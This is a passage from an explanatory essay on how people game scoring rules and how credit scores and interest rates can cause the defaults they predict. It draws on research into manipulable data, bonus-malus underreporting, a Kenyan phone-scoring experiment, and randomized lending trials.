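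In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), Frankel and Kartik proved a general version of this result, that a decision-maker should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than the best statistical fit would. It has to commit because the lower weight makes the data look more trustworthy. At a weight of 0.5, people game less, and a new regression on their scores would give a weight of 0.67. A lender that retrained its model automatically would adopt the higher weight and undo the improvement.

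The optimum is also more attractive here than it was for the lender that lowered its error by predicting zero default. Natural scores don't respond to the rule, so the lender can reduce its error only by learning more about them. People also waste less effort on gaming.

### When a rule leads people to improve

A rule can also lead people to put effort into something useful. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when this is possible. In its model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, and the evaluator sees only the features.

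Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of study adds 1 point to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to the test mark alone, and an hour of looking up answers adds 1.5 points to the homework mark alone. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating raises the grade more than an hour of study. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 1 point to the grade and an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 0.75, so the student studies.

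If an hour of cheating or copying added 2.5 points instead, no weights would work. The student could replace an hour of study with half an hour of each and gain 1.25 points on both marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever people can't do better by moving effort from the desired actions to others, some rule will induce the desired effort, and a weighted sum of the features is enough. An insurer that doubts its customers' mileage estimates might apply this by also using the odometer reading from an annual inspection, since driving less lowers both figures but a false estimate lowers only one.

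Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that motor insurance has an advantage over the classroom, because the driver and the insurer both want to avoid an accident. A student may want to learn only for the grade.

The evaluator in this model already knows which actions are worth encouraging. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, showed how much that assumes. They define the improvement that a rule produces as

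average outcome after people respond to the rule − average outcome before

A pricing rule encourages improvement if the behavior it rewards lowers risk, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Suppose an insurer finds that people who pay their bills on time have fewer accidents, and offers them a discount. If paying promptly makes people more careful, the discount may prevent accidents. If careful people simply tend both to pay on time and to drive safely, customers will set up automatic payments and drive as they did before. The insurer's past records could look the same in either case.

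Miller and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable. Any method that could always find a rule that encourages improvement, whenever one exists, could also be used to discover which features cause the outcome. Finding such a rule is therefore at least as hard as working out cause and effect, which generally takes experiments or strong assumptions.

Pricing only on causes isn't enough, either. Speeding tickets don't cause accidents, but a discount for having none may still make the roads safer if the easiest way to avoid a ticket is to slow down. If using an app that warns of speed cameras is easier, the same discount encourages gaming. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule based entirely on a non-causal feature improves the outcome. The insurer therefore needs to know how difficult each response is for its customers and how it changes their risk. Researchers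 in Kenya have estimated this difficulty by experiment.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) presents a training method that allows for changes in both people's features and their outcomes. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who only partly know the rule or the effects of their own actions. This is probably the usual situation with a credit score, and it means a lender can design a rule with good incentives and still not get the behavior it wanted.

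### Outguessing and coordination

People may also think about how others will respond. If everyone learns that a certain change raises their score, the lender's next model will give that change less weight, so an applicant who anticipates this might try something else. Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, found that thinking ahead in this way brings no lasting benefit. When feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge, it reaches the same stable model however many steps ahead people think, but it does so faster when they think further ahead. If each round of retraining normally cuts the distance to the stable model to 0.4 times its previous size, it cuts it to 0.16 times when everyone thinks one step further ahead.

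People can achieve more by coordinating, because a large group can change the model itself. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which people can alter the outcomes they report but not their features. One person's false report has almost no effect on the model, but if everyone reports the outcomes they want it to predict, the model will predict those outcomes once it is retrained.

A group's gain from coordinating depends on how its interests relate to the firm's. If those interests are identical or exactly opposed, coordinating the whole population brings no benefit. Zhu and colleagues also simulated a group of borrowers who misreported their age or number of dependents to increase a lender's error. The gain per member was highest when the group was tiny and fell as it grew, because the lender's model adapted to the behavior of a large group.

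Drivers who hide small accidents also change the outcomes a firm learns from. They don't need to coordinate, because each gains individually.

### The hunger for bonus

Experience rating raises or lowers a premium according to past claims. Motor insurers often use a bonus-malus system, which moves a driver to a lower premium class after a year without claims and to a higher one after a claim. The size of the claim usually does not affect the change in class, so drivers have a reason to hide small losses, an incentive actuaries call the "hunger for bonus".

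The driver should hide any loss smaller than the present value of the extra premiums that a claim would bring. Suppose a claim raises the premium by 150 a year for two years, starting a year from now, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The threshold is

150 ÷ 1.05 + 150 ÷ 1.05² ≈ 279

If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000, which makes small losses common and large ones rare, the shares that go unreported are

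- of accidents: 1 − e^(−0.279) ≈ 24 percent
- of the total value of losses: 1 − 1.279 × e^(−0.279) ≈ 3 percent

The insurer sees 24 percent fewer accidents than happen, and the average claim it pays is 1,279 instead of 1,000. It therefore underestimates frequency and overestimates severity, but the two errors nearly cancel, and its pure premium falls by only 3 percent. If the policy has a deductible, which the driver must pay on every claim, the threshold is higher by that amount.

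A real ladder complicates the sum in two ways. By claiming, the driver also gives up the discount for a year without claims, so the right comparison is between the class above and the class below. Later accidents matter too, because they may push the driver up the ladder anyway. *Optimal Claiming Strategies in Bonus Malus Systems and Implied Markov Chains* (2017) therefore defines V(s) as the expected cost, in today's money, of all future premiums and hidden losses for a driver in class s. With at most one accident a year, the threshold is

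V(class after a claim) − V(class after no claim)

The thresholds depend on V, and V depends on how the driver uses the thresholds, so they have to be calculated together. The paper criticizes newspaper advice that ignores future accidents. It also notes that insurers suggest a simpler version of this reasoning to customers who are about to report a small loss, as had recently happened to one of its authors.

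In *La soif du bonus*, Lemaire (1977) had already solved a version of the problem that allows several accidents a year. The method starts by assuming that a driver reports every accident. It calculates the cost of being in each class, uses the differences to set better reporting thresholds, and repeats until the thresholds stop changing. Lemaire applied it to the system that all Belgian insurers had to use from 1971, which had 18 classes and premiums from 60 to 200 percent of the base rate. A driver went down one class after a year without claims, up two for the first claim in a year and up three for each further claim.

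With a base premium of 10,000 francs, a new private driver should have left any loss up to 8,915 francs unclaimed, and a driver in the cheapest class any loss up to 2,511. The highest thresholds came from a rule that returned drivers in the expensive classes to class 10 after four years without a claim. A driver in class 15 who had completed three of those years was better off paying for a loss of up to 25,618 francs than making a claim in the fourth.

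Lemaire calculated that if every private driver followed this strategy, about 41 percent of accidents would eventually go unreported. The number of claims per driver would fall from 0.21 to 0.124 a year, and 72 percent of drivers would be in the cheapest class, compared with 46 percent if they reported every accident. The insurer would lose an average of 597 francs per driver per year, less what it saved on handling small claims. These figures are for drivers who calculate perfectly, so researchers have to measure how many accidents real drivers leave unreported.

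### Timing and competition

Two papers from January 2026 make the theory more realistic. *To report or not to report* (Enzi and Thonhauser, 2026) lets accidents happen at any moment in a contract that ends on a fixed date. Reporting an accident immediately moves the driver to a more expensive class, and the driver has to go a set period without another report to get back. In some earlier models, the driver moved to the better class whenever an accident went unreported, which would require the insurer to know about the accident.

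In the new model, the threshold depends on how long ago the driver last reported a claim and how long the contract has left. Enzi and Thonhauser found no formula for it but showed how to calculate it numerically. If the premium within each class is constant, for example, a driver who reported an accident yesterday has made no progress towards the cheaper class and loses nothing by reporting another today, but a driver who is a week from returning to that class has a lot to lose. Near the end of the contract, a higher premium hardly matters unless the next insurer can see the record.

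Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium*, added a second insurer. Customers can switch, but their class goes with them, so they can't escape a bad record by leaving. As a result, the reporting threshold is the same whichever insurer they are with. If there are only two classes, a claim affects only the next year's premium, and the threshold is simply

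discount factor × penalty rate × expected premium in the good class next year

Liang and colleagues worked through a case in which the penalty is 25 percent and 80 percent of customers prefer the first insurer when prices are equal. The first insurer charges about 35.8 in the good class and the second about 33.5. The formula gives a threshold of about 8.6, only 6 percent of the average loss, so customers hide very little. When customers care more about price, both insurers charge less. Since the threshold is proportional to the premium, competition should also reduce underreporting. That conclusion depends on both insurers using the same fixed penalty rate. The result might be different if they could also compete on the penalty, for example by offering to forgive a first accident.

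### What the insurer learns from reported claims

Whether hiding a loss counts as gaming depends on what the insurer is trying to predict. If it wants to predict how often customers have accidents, hiding a loss is gaming, because it improves the driver's record without making the driving safer. If it only wants to predict what it will have to pay, a hidden loss saves it money, and the driver has improved by Miller and colleagues' definition. An insurer that trains its model on claims is optimizing for predicting payments. But it may have introduced the bonus-malus system to reward safe driving, and the model could appear successful even if nobody drives more carefully.

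Hidden losses also affect the data for the next tariff. Lemaire had to use accidents from 1970, the year before the Belgian system began, because small claims were already disappearing from newer records faster than inflation could explain.

Walhin and Paris (2000), in *The True Claim Amount and Frequency Distributions Within a Bonus-Malus System*, tried to estimate unreported accidents by running Lemaire's method in reverse. They assumed that some drivers report everything and the rest follow the best reporting strategy, then looked for the accident rates that would produce the claims the insurer saw. In their example, which combines a real portfolio's claim counts with invented claim sizes, 59 percent of drivers were hiding losses. The true accident rate was 0.212 a year, compared with a reported rate of 0.155, but the pure premium was only 3 percent too low.

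The errors mattered more when Walhin and Paris divided drivers by risk. True accident rates were 17 percent above the reported rates for the safest group, 47 percent for the middle group and 16 percent for the riskiest. The riskiest drivers hid a smaller share of their accidents than the middle group because they were mostly near the top of the ladder, where another claim could hardly raise their premium. The middle group reported 4.5 times as many accidents as the safest group but actually had 5.7 times as many. An insurer that set its rating factors from reported claims would rank the three groups correctly but underestimate how much riskier the middle group was than the safest.

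## Experiments on how people respond to being scored

Theories of gaming depend on how hard it is for people to change each feature, which a lender's ordinary records don't show. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this difficulty by paying 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to use their phones differently. They used the measurements to build scoring rules that account for gaming, and tested those rules against standard ones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* first appeared in 2020 as *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

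The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender scores applicants on data from their phones. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to what an app predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income.

### Paying for one behavior at a time

The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of texts sent and the average battery level. Each week it offered participants a challenge. In control weeks it paid them the same amount however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their natural behavior. In other weeks it paid for a single behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers set the rates at random and sometimes deducted money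 for a behavior instead of rewarding it.

To turn the responses into costs, they assumed that each further change is harder than the last. If a person would naturally send x₀ texts a week and sends x instead, the cost to that person is

½ × c × (x − x₀)²

Someone who earns β for each text keeps adding texts until the next one costs as much as it pays, which happens at

x = x₀ + β/c

The researchers could therefore work out c from how much people changed their behavior for a given payment. These changes were roughly proportional to the payment, as the formula requires, although people reacted less to deductions than to rewards.

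The table gives some of the costs that Björkegren and colleagues estimated, and what the formula predicts from them for a payment of one cent per action.

| Behavior | Cost c (US cents) | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person who texts you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

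Texts were much easier to change than calls, and simple counts were easier to change than averages or measures of variation. People could also recruit others to help. Paying for missed incoming calls increased the number of texts participants sent, perhaps because they were asking friends to call. But the individual estimates are imprecise. A direct comparison of paid and unpaid weeks gives about 25 extra texts for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16.

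A feature's predictive power is a poor guide to how easy it is to game. Average battery level was one of the best predictors in the data, but people could change it easily. Participants who rated their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9 percent easier on average, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### Fitting a rule to the data it will produce

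A linear rule with one feature pays α + βx. Let y be the amount that the payer would ideally give a person, based on their true income or other characteristic. The standard method assumes natural behavior and chooses α and β to minimize the average of

(y − α − βx₀)²

The strategy-robust method puts in the behavior that the rule itself will cause, and minimizes the average of

(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²

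This is the rule's performative risk. If the model of behavior is right, the method finds the performative optimum among linear rules without retraining.

As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the damage comes from differences in gaming ability that the payer can't see. The researchers therefore simulated each person at several random levels of ability, based on the variation they had seen in the single-behavior weeks, and chose the weights with the lowest average error. Features that are easy to change tend to get less weight, because differences in gaming ability distort them most.

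Without this allowance for unseen differences, the model of gaming predicted the performance of disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody would respond. Too large an allowance made the predictions worse than that. A lender that copied the method would have to tune the size of the allowance, probably by deploying a rule and observing the results.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated how retraining, the usual remedy, can go wrong. In an example with three features and numbers chosen to make gaming very damaging, a standard regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on natural behavior and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining switched back and forth between two kinds of rule, with errors of about 1,500 and 4,200, and had not settled after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule's error was about 7. In a simulation using the costs from Kenya, retraining did almost as well as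 the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than never retraining.

### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the last phase of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as a certain type, such as high-income earners. It used either a robust rule or a standard one fitted by LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. All participants saw the target and the reward, and some also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn by using their phones differently.

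The standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid a little less for calls and deducted only 0.107 cents for each text sent. It ignored texts received and made a small deduction for evening texts instead. According to the cost formula, a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule and 3 fewer under the robust one.

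When participants had to guess at the formula, only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behavior, across all the targets, went in the direction it rewarded. When they could see the formula, 75 percent did, though most of these estimates were not statistically significant on their own.

The researchers measured error as the typical gap (root mean squared) between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them. Disclosing the standard rules raised their error from $3.78 to $4.64, or 23 percent. Disclosing the robust rules raised their error from $3.71 to $4.13, or about 11 percent. For a lender considering replacing a hidden standard model with a disclosed robust one, the relevant increase is from $3.78 to $4.13, or 9.3 percent.

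When both sets of rules were open, the robust rules beat the standard ones by $0.51 across all targets, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the gap was $0.19 and could easily have been due to chance. The choice of targets probably increased the robust rules' advantage. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight favored targets for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, and they note that these targets may be unusually sensitive to gaming (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2026, online appendix).

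The appendix also checks the results for people whom the app had never paid for any of the behaviors in the rule they faced. In this group, the disclosed robust rules still had a smaller error than the disclosed standard ones ($4.11 versus $4.68). But the hidden standard rules had an error of $5.12, so disclosure appeared to reduce the error. The $5.12 figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45, and doesn't overturn the main result. But it makes the 23 percent loss from transparency less certain than the robust rules' advantage when everyone can see the formula.

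### From phone payments to loans

The average weekly payout was similar to a typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80. Since participants could keep the money and borrowers have to repay it, gaming the app may even have paid more than gaming a lender into a first small loan. Organized fraud can pay far more than either. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a scammer who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in one day.

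A more important limitation is that each challenge lasted less than a week, and nobody who had seen the formula for a target later faced a hidden rule for the same target. Loan applicants can try repeatedly and share what they learn with friends, so the experiment may overstate how well secrecy works over time, and therefore how much is lost by giving it up.

The rules were also simpler than a lender's would be. Each used at most three features so that people could read it on a small screen. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income. The payment rose smoothly with the score, whereas many lenders use a cutoff.

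Most importantly, the experiment involved no loans to repay. A week of extra phone calls doesn't change a person's income or intelligence, so any response to the rule was gaming. The experiment shows that people who know the formula will change the features that are easy to change, and that whoever pays them can plan for this. The 23 percent loss is specific to this setting, and no lender should expect the same one.

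A lender might be able to learn which of its features are easy to change without repeating the whole experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each feature. But in simulations, robust rules built on the guesses did much better than the standard rule at predicting income, and about the same at predicting intelligence.

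### Loans that people take to raise their scores

When people respond to a real credit score, their ability to repay can change along with the features used to score them. With a credit-builder loan, for example, the lender usually holds the money in a locked account, reports the borrower's monthly payments to the credit bureaus, and releases the money at the end of the loan. The borrower may develop a habit of paying on time and become more likely to repay other debts, or the loan may only add a good record to the file of someone who would have paid their debts anyway, which raises the score without changing the risk.

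Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, tested a credit-building loan at a credit union in St. Louis. The trial took place in 2014 and 2015 and included 1,531 members who were interested in the loan, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Credit-Building Loan Product on Credit Scores*. The researchers used a randomized encouragement design, in which they make a product easier or more attractive for a random group to take up, then compare everyone in that group with everyone else.

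On average, the loan had no effect on credit scores. It raised some people's scores and lowered others' by large amounts, depending on how active they had already been in installment credit (loans with fixed regular payments). Scores fell where people missed payments on debts they already had, so other lenders bore part of the cost. Burke and colleagues concluded in an earlier working paper that the new monthly payment, though modest, was too much for many people to manage.

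The credit union's own records would have made the loan look more effective, because people who took it later improved their scores relative to those who did not. Since the loan had no effect on average, Burke and colleagues inferred that it had attracted people whose scores were going to rise anyway. Taking the loan was therefore a useful signal to lenders, but the signal would probably weaken if lenders began to reward it.

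In the working paper, Burke and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the loan made credit scores worse at predicting default in some cases. One possible reason is that scores rise too much when borrowers make payments on a loan that carries little risk for the lender. The researchers proposed changes to the categories credit bureaus use for reporting and to how providers offer the loans.

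The trial was closer to ordinary lending than the Kenya experiment was, because people had real debts and could damage their credit records. Its participants all came from one credit union and already wanted the product, so the balance of gains and losses could differ elsewhere. The harm to existing loans is the result most likely to recur in other settings, since the only condition it requires is that a household has little money to spare.

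### Showing borrowers a prediction about themselves

Disclosure can affect repayment even if people cannot change their features. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) studied this with 566 people as borrowers in an online investment game. An investor started with 10 units of money and could keep them or send them all to the borrower. If the investor sent them, the borrower received 30 units and could return any number, including none.

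Before the game, participants answered survey questions without knowing their purpose. A machine-learning model used 12 of the answers to predict whether each person would return more than 10 units, enough for the investor to make a profit. In tests on earlier data, the model had been right 63 percent of the time.

Borrowers who heard nothing about a prediction returned 12.15 units on average. When they learned that the investor had seen a favorable prediction from the model, they returned 13.45. When they learned that the investor had trusted them despite an unfavorable prediction, they returned 9.13.

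Bauer and Gill suggest that people may treat a prediction as a starting point for judging what others expect of them. In versions where the investor had not seen the prediction, repayments still moved towards it, to 13.22 and 10.45. They suggest that the further drop to 9.13 may have come from a convenient excuse, that an investor who ignored a bad prediction can't have expected much back. Borrowers' own guesses support this, as they thought an investor who had overridden a bad prediction expected only 5.79 units, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction.

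Borrowers used an unfavorable prediction as an excuse to return less only when it came from a machine. When human experts had made the prediction and the investor had overridden it, borrowers returned 12.03 units, almost the same as with no prediction. They seem to have thought that investors trusted experts more than machines, and so saw the decision to ignore the experts as a kindness they should reciprocate.

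Most of the change in behavior came from wrong predictions, and correct ones had no significant effect. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to estimate who was naturally inclined to return money. People with that inclination cut their repayments by 31 percent when the model predicted they would be selfish. Less generous people returned 32 percent more when the model predicted they would be generous. The survey question was a rough guide, matching what people did in the game only 63 percent of the time when there was no prediction.

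Disclosure raised the model's accuracy by 19.4 percent because people's behavior moved towards its wrong predictions. In the terms of performative prediction, the gain came from steering. Disclosure did not always help investors. Those who trusted a borrower with a bad prediction got back less than the 10 units they had sent, but they would have made a profit without any prediction. An investor who cared about money would want borrowers to hear only favorable predictions, even if disclosing the bad ones made the model more accurate.

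These effects are probably larger than a bank would see. Each unit was worth 10 cents, the game took about 10 minutes, and borrowers could keep everything without a penalty or a mark on their credit record. They also had to say what they would do under both predictions before learning their own, which may have led some to think their answers should differ. In the game, the prediction changed only what borrowers thought others expected, not their ability to repay, so the results don't measure self-fulfilling default. Bauer and Gill think that a real borrower who got a loan despite a low score, and later learned of the score, might pay late rather than default completely.

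## Whether worse scores and higher interest rates cause default

People with poor credit scores and expensive loans default more often than other borrowers. They would do so even if scores and interest rates had no effect on anyone, because lenders give poor scores and high rates to people they expect to default. To measure self-fulfilling default, researchers need to compare borrowers who were equally risky to begin with but then got different interest rates or scores. Lenders in South Africa and Mexico made this possible by setting interest rates at random, and credit scoring rules in the United States have done so by accident.

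### Three random interest rates in South Africa

If borrowers see a random interest rate before they apply, it can affect default by changing both who takes the loan and how large the payments are. An expensive loan may also give borrowers less reason to stay on good terms with the lender. Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated these three effects in *Observing Unobservables* by working with a large South African lender that randomized three interest rates instead of one.

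The lender made small loans without collateral to working people who generally couldn't borrow from banks. A typical loan was 1,000 rand (about $150), or a third of the typical borrower's monthly income, and ran for four months. Three quarters of customers were in the riskiest category, which normally paid 11.75 percent a month. In 2003 the lender wrote to about 58,000 former customers with good repayment records, offering each a random rate between 3.25 percent a month and their usual rate. About 5,000 applied, and 4,348 got a loan.

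Customers knew only the rate in the letter when they decided whether to apply. After a loan officer had approved the loan and agreed on its size, a computer showed the contract rate, which was lower than the rate in the letter for 41 percent of borrowers. Once the paperwork was complete, the branch manager told a randomly chosen 47 percent of borrowers that they could have the same low rate on any further loans for a year, as long as they kept up their payments. The others would go back to their normal rate after the first loan.

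Karlan and Zinman measured selection by comparing people who paid the same contract rate but had responded to different offers. They measured the burden of the payments by comparing people who had responded to the same offer but paid different rates. The promise about future loans changed neither who had applied nor what they owed, so any effect it had on repayment must have come from the incentive.

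The table shows the effects in percentage points. A one-point cut here means one point off the monthly interest rate.

| Measure of default | Average | Promise of cheaper future loans | One-point cut in contract rate | One-point cut in offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt overdue | 9% | −1.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | −2.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Loan sent to collection | 12% | −2.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

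The promise reduced all three measures by between 13 and 21 percent of their averages, which is the basis for Karlan and Zinman's rough estimate that moral hazard explains 13 to 21 percent of default. Borrowers who heard the promise owed exactly as much each month as those who didn't, but more of them paid, so the estimate is not the share of defaults that high interest rates cause. In an earlier version of the paper, Karlan and Zinman (2007) called the promise their sharpest test of moral hazard because it left monthly payments unchanged, whereas a lower contract rate also leaves the borrower with more money.

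The effects of the contract rate and the offer rate were small, and only one of the six estimates in the table was even marginally significant. This is only weak evidence against self-fulfilling default, because the experiment hardly changed what people had to pay. The average discount of 3.5 percentage points a month saved at most 35 rand a month on a typical loan, or about 1 percent of the typical borrower's income. The estimate for overdue debt implies that even a discount of that size would reduce it by nearly 2 percentage points, about as much as the promise did, but the experiment was too imprecise to tell whether this effect was real.

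The borrowers were also unusually reliable. All had repaid the lender before, and repeat customers normally defaulted about half as often as new ones. None paid more than their normal rate, so the experiment can't show what happens when a lender raises the rate for a borrower who is already struggling.

### A 30-point rate cut in Mexico

A trial in Mexico changed borrowers' interest rates by more and for longer. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) studied 144,000 customers of a large bank who held a card aimed at people with little or no credit history. By 2010, the card accounted for about 15 percent of all first formal loans in the country. From March 2007 to May 2009, the bank randomly assigned each customer an annual interest rate of 15, 25, 35 or 45 percent and a minimum monthly payment of 5 or 10 percent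 of the amount due. All of them already had the card, so the new terms couldn't affect who took it out.

About 19 percent of cardholders defaulted during the 26 months. Cutting the interest rate by two-thirds, from 45 to 15 percent, reduced default by 2.5 percentage points, a 13 percent drop. Regulators at the Mexican central bank had predicted a drop of 8.6 points on average, and researchers on a social science forecasting site had predicted 5 points.

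The interest rate had no effect on default among the newest customers, who had held the card for less than a year when the trial began. They were also the riskiest, with about 36 percent defaulting, compared with 18 percent of people who had held the card for at least two years. A lender has little information about new borrowers, and in this trial it could not compensate by adjusting the rate to reduce default.

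Doubling the minimum payment tests the burden more directly, because it takes more cash from the borrower every month without adding to the debt. Default rose by 0.8 points during the trial. After the trial, when the bank had returned everyone to the same minimum, default was about 1 point lower among people who had faced the higher one. Castellanos and colleagues think that the higher payments strained people's budgets at first and later helped by reducing their debt.

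Losing a job affected default far more than either change. Castellanos and colleagues matched the cardholders to social security records and studied people whose employers had laid off many workers, since these people had probably not lost their jobs because of their own behavior. Job loss raised the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over the next 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point rate change over the same period. Forty-three percent of cardholders with formal jobs lost one, and the researchers estimate that job loss explains about 14 percent of all defaults on the card.

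The difference seems to come mostly from how much money people lost. Losing 1,000 pesos in cash flow over 18 months was associated with a rise in default of 0.36 to 0.51 percentage points, whether the cause was a higher interest rate, a higher minimum payment or a lost job. On those figures, the 30-point rate change cost the average cardholder only about 2,000 to 3,000 pesos over the 18 months. Castellanos and colleagues describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but it helps explain the small effect, since interest on a small balance isn't a large part of most people's budgets, even at a high rate. A much smaller rate change on a car loan or a mortgage could take more out of a household's income and might cause more defaults.

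For a card lender, the feedback in this trial was weak. Raising the interest rate by 30 percentage points raised the default rate by 2.5 points, or about 0.08 points per point of interest. If the lender charged an extra point of interest for each extra point of predicted default, each extra point of predicted default would therefore raise actual default by about 0.08 points, compared with 0.4 in the earlier stable-point example, and retraining would settle almost at once.

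### A credit score that depends on the calendar

An experiment at one lender misses much of the effect of a poor score, because every other lender that uses the score can also refuse an application, cut a credit limit or charge more.

Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found a way to isolate the effect of the score. When someone applies for credit, the lender usually checks their credit report, and the credit bureau records an inquiry. Inquiries tend to lower the score slightly because they suggest that the person is looking for more debt. So as not to penalize people for comparing offers, some scores count all the inquiries within 14 days as one. VantageScore, a widely used US credit score, does this even if the inquiries are for different kinds of loan, according to Experian's *Do Multiple Loan Inquiries Affect Your Credit Score?*

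Under a rule like this, a person whose second inquiry comes just inside the 14 days has one counted inquiry, while a person with an otherwise identical credit report who waits slightly longer has two. Deleting old default records, by contrast, changes both the score and what lenders can see.

Duarte and Fonseca compared people on either side of the cutoff. An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but raised it by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with derogatory marks, which are records of past trouble such as seriously late payments. For this group, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling.

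Suppose that people in this group whose scores are 50 points lower default 20 percentage points more often (the numbers are invented). At least 13 percent of that gap, or 2.6 percentage points, would come from the effect of the score itself. The rest, up to 17.4 percentage points, could come from differences in risk that the score correctly predicted.

The 3.2-percentage-point increase is large for such a small change in the score, and it can't apply at every level. If every five-point drop had the same effect, a 100-point drop would add 64 percentage points to the default rate. A small drop may matter mainly to people it pushes below a lender's cutoff, because they can then be refused credit. People with clean records are more likely to have savings or another lender, which could explain why the clean group didn't respond.

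The comparison would be misleading if people who know about the rule hurry to finish their applications in time and are also better at managing their money. They would end up on the favorable side of the cutoff and default less for reasons unrelated to the score. If this were the main explanation, though, a difference might also appear among people with clean records.

Lenders also don't all use the same score. According to myFICO, FICO's consumer site, newer versions of the rival FICO score give people 45 days to compare offers for a mortgage, car loan or student loan. A lender using one of these versions would treat inquiries 14 and 15 days apart the same. If many of the lenders in Duarte and Fonseca's data used these versions, the effect of a score drop that every lender could see would be larger than their estimate.

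### Why another estimate is so much larger

In *Can Credit Rating Affect Credit Risk?*, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth also studied how a score affects borrowers of similar risk. A regulatory change in March 2020 had left similar borrowers on an online lending marketplace with different scores. According to the abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*, a FICO score one standard deviation higher reduced default over the following year by 76 percent.

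The 76 percent and 13 percent figures measure different things. The 13 percent is a share of the relationship between scores and default. The 76 percent is the proportional fall in default after a score change of one standard deviation, which is likely to be tens of points. If 8 percent of the marketplace's borrowers would otherwise have defaulted (an invented figure), a 76 percent reduction would be about 6 percentage points. Duarte and Fonseca found an effect about half that size from a change of only five score points, although only among people with derogatory marks.

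Estimates of how much of the relationship is self-fulfilling are still hard to reconcile. If people with scores one standard deviation higher ordinarily default 80 percent less, an effect of 76 percent would leave almost nothing for real differences in risk to explain. That is hard to believe of borrowers in general, because lenders would have little reason to pay for a score that only predicted its own consequences. Duarte and Fonseca's estimate of "at least" 13 percent allows for a larger share, but probably not for nearly all of the relationship.

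The findings may differ partly because the studies covered different borrowers. Duarte and Fonseca found a strong effect in one group and none in another, so the average effect depends on the mix of people in the data. Borrowers on a lending marketplace may have needed credit more, and had fewer other ways to get it, than most Americans with a credit score.

The timing may matter even more, because Purnanandam and Wirth followed their borrowers through the first year of the pandemic. The share of people with subprime scores fell faster than before, and *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (2021), a Federal Reserve note, attributes this largely to the CARES Act, which let many borrowers postpone payments without damaging their credit records. If the people whose scores the new rule raised were also more likely to postpone payments, they would have defaulted less for that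 reason too. Banks were also tightening their standards for consumer loans, and when credit is scarce, a low score may shut someone out completely instead of just making loans more expensive. But the same note found that credit inquiries had fallen, which suggests fewer people were trying to borrow, so it isn't clear how much the tighter standards mattered.

The length of the study could also affect the result, because a better score can eventually lead to more debt. In *Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, Chava, Paradkar and Zhang compared people who took a marketplace loan with neighbors with similar credit histories who wanted credit but hadn't got it. The borrowers' card balances fell by 42 percent after the loan, and their scores rose by 21 points. Banks then raised their card limits, and within a year their card balances had returned to their original level, while they still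 had the new loan to repay. In a later version of the paper, Chava and Paradkar reported a sharp rise in card defaults, especially among subprime borrowers.

These borrowers had also taken on a new loan, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of their better score. But it shows how a higher score could help in the first year, by making credit cheaper and easier to get, and do harm later. Purnanandam and Wirth used a one-year window, so they might have measured only the benefit. Duarte and Fonseca followed people for two years and still found that a lower score harmed those with past problems.

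For now, the 14-day rule gives the more useful estimate because it changes the score by a small, known amount without changing the credit report. The 76 percent figure may be right for the people and the year it describes, but a lender shouldn't use it to forecast the effect of giving all its customers better scores.

### When a score gets credit for the defaults it causes

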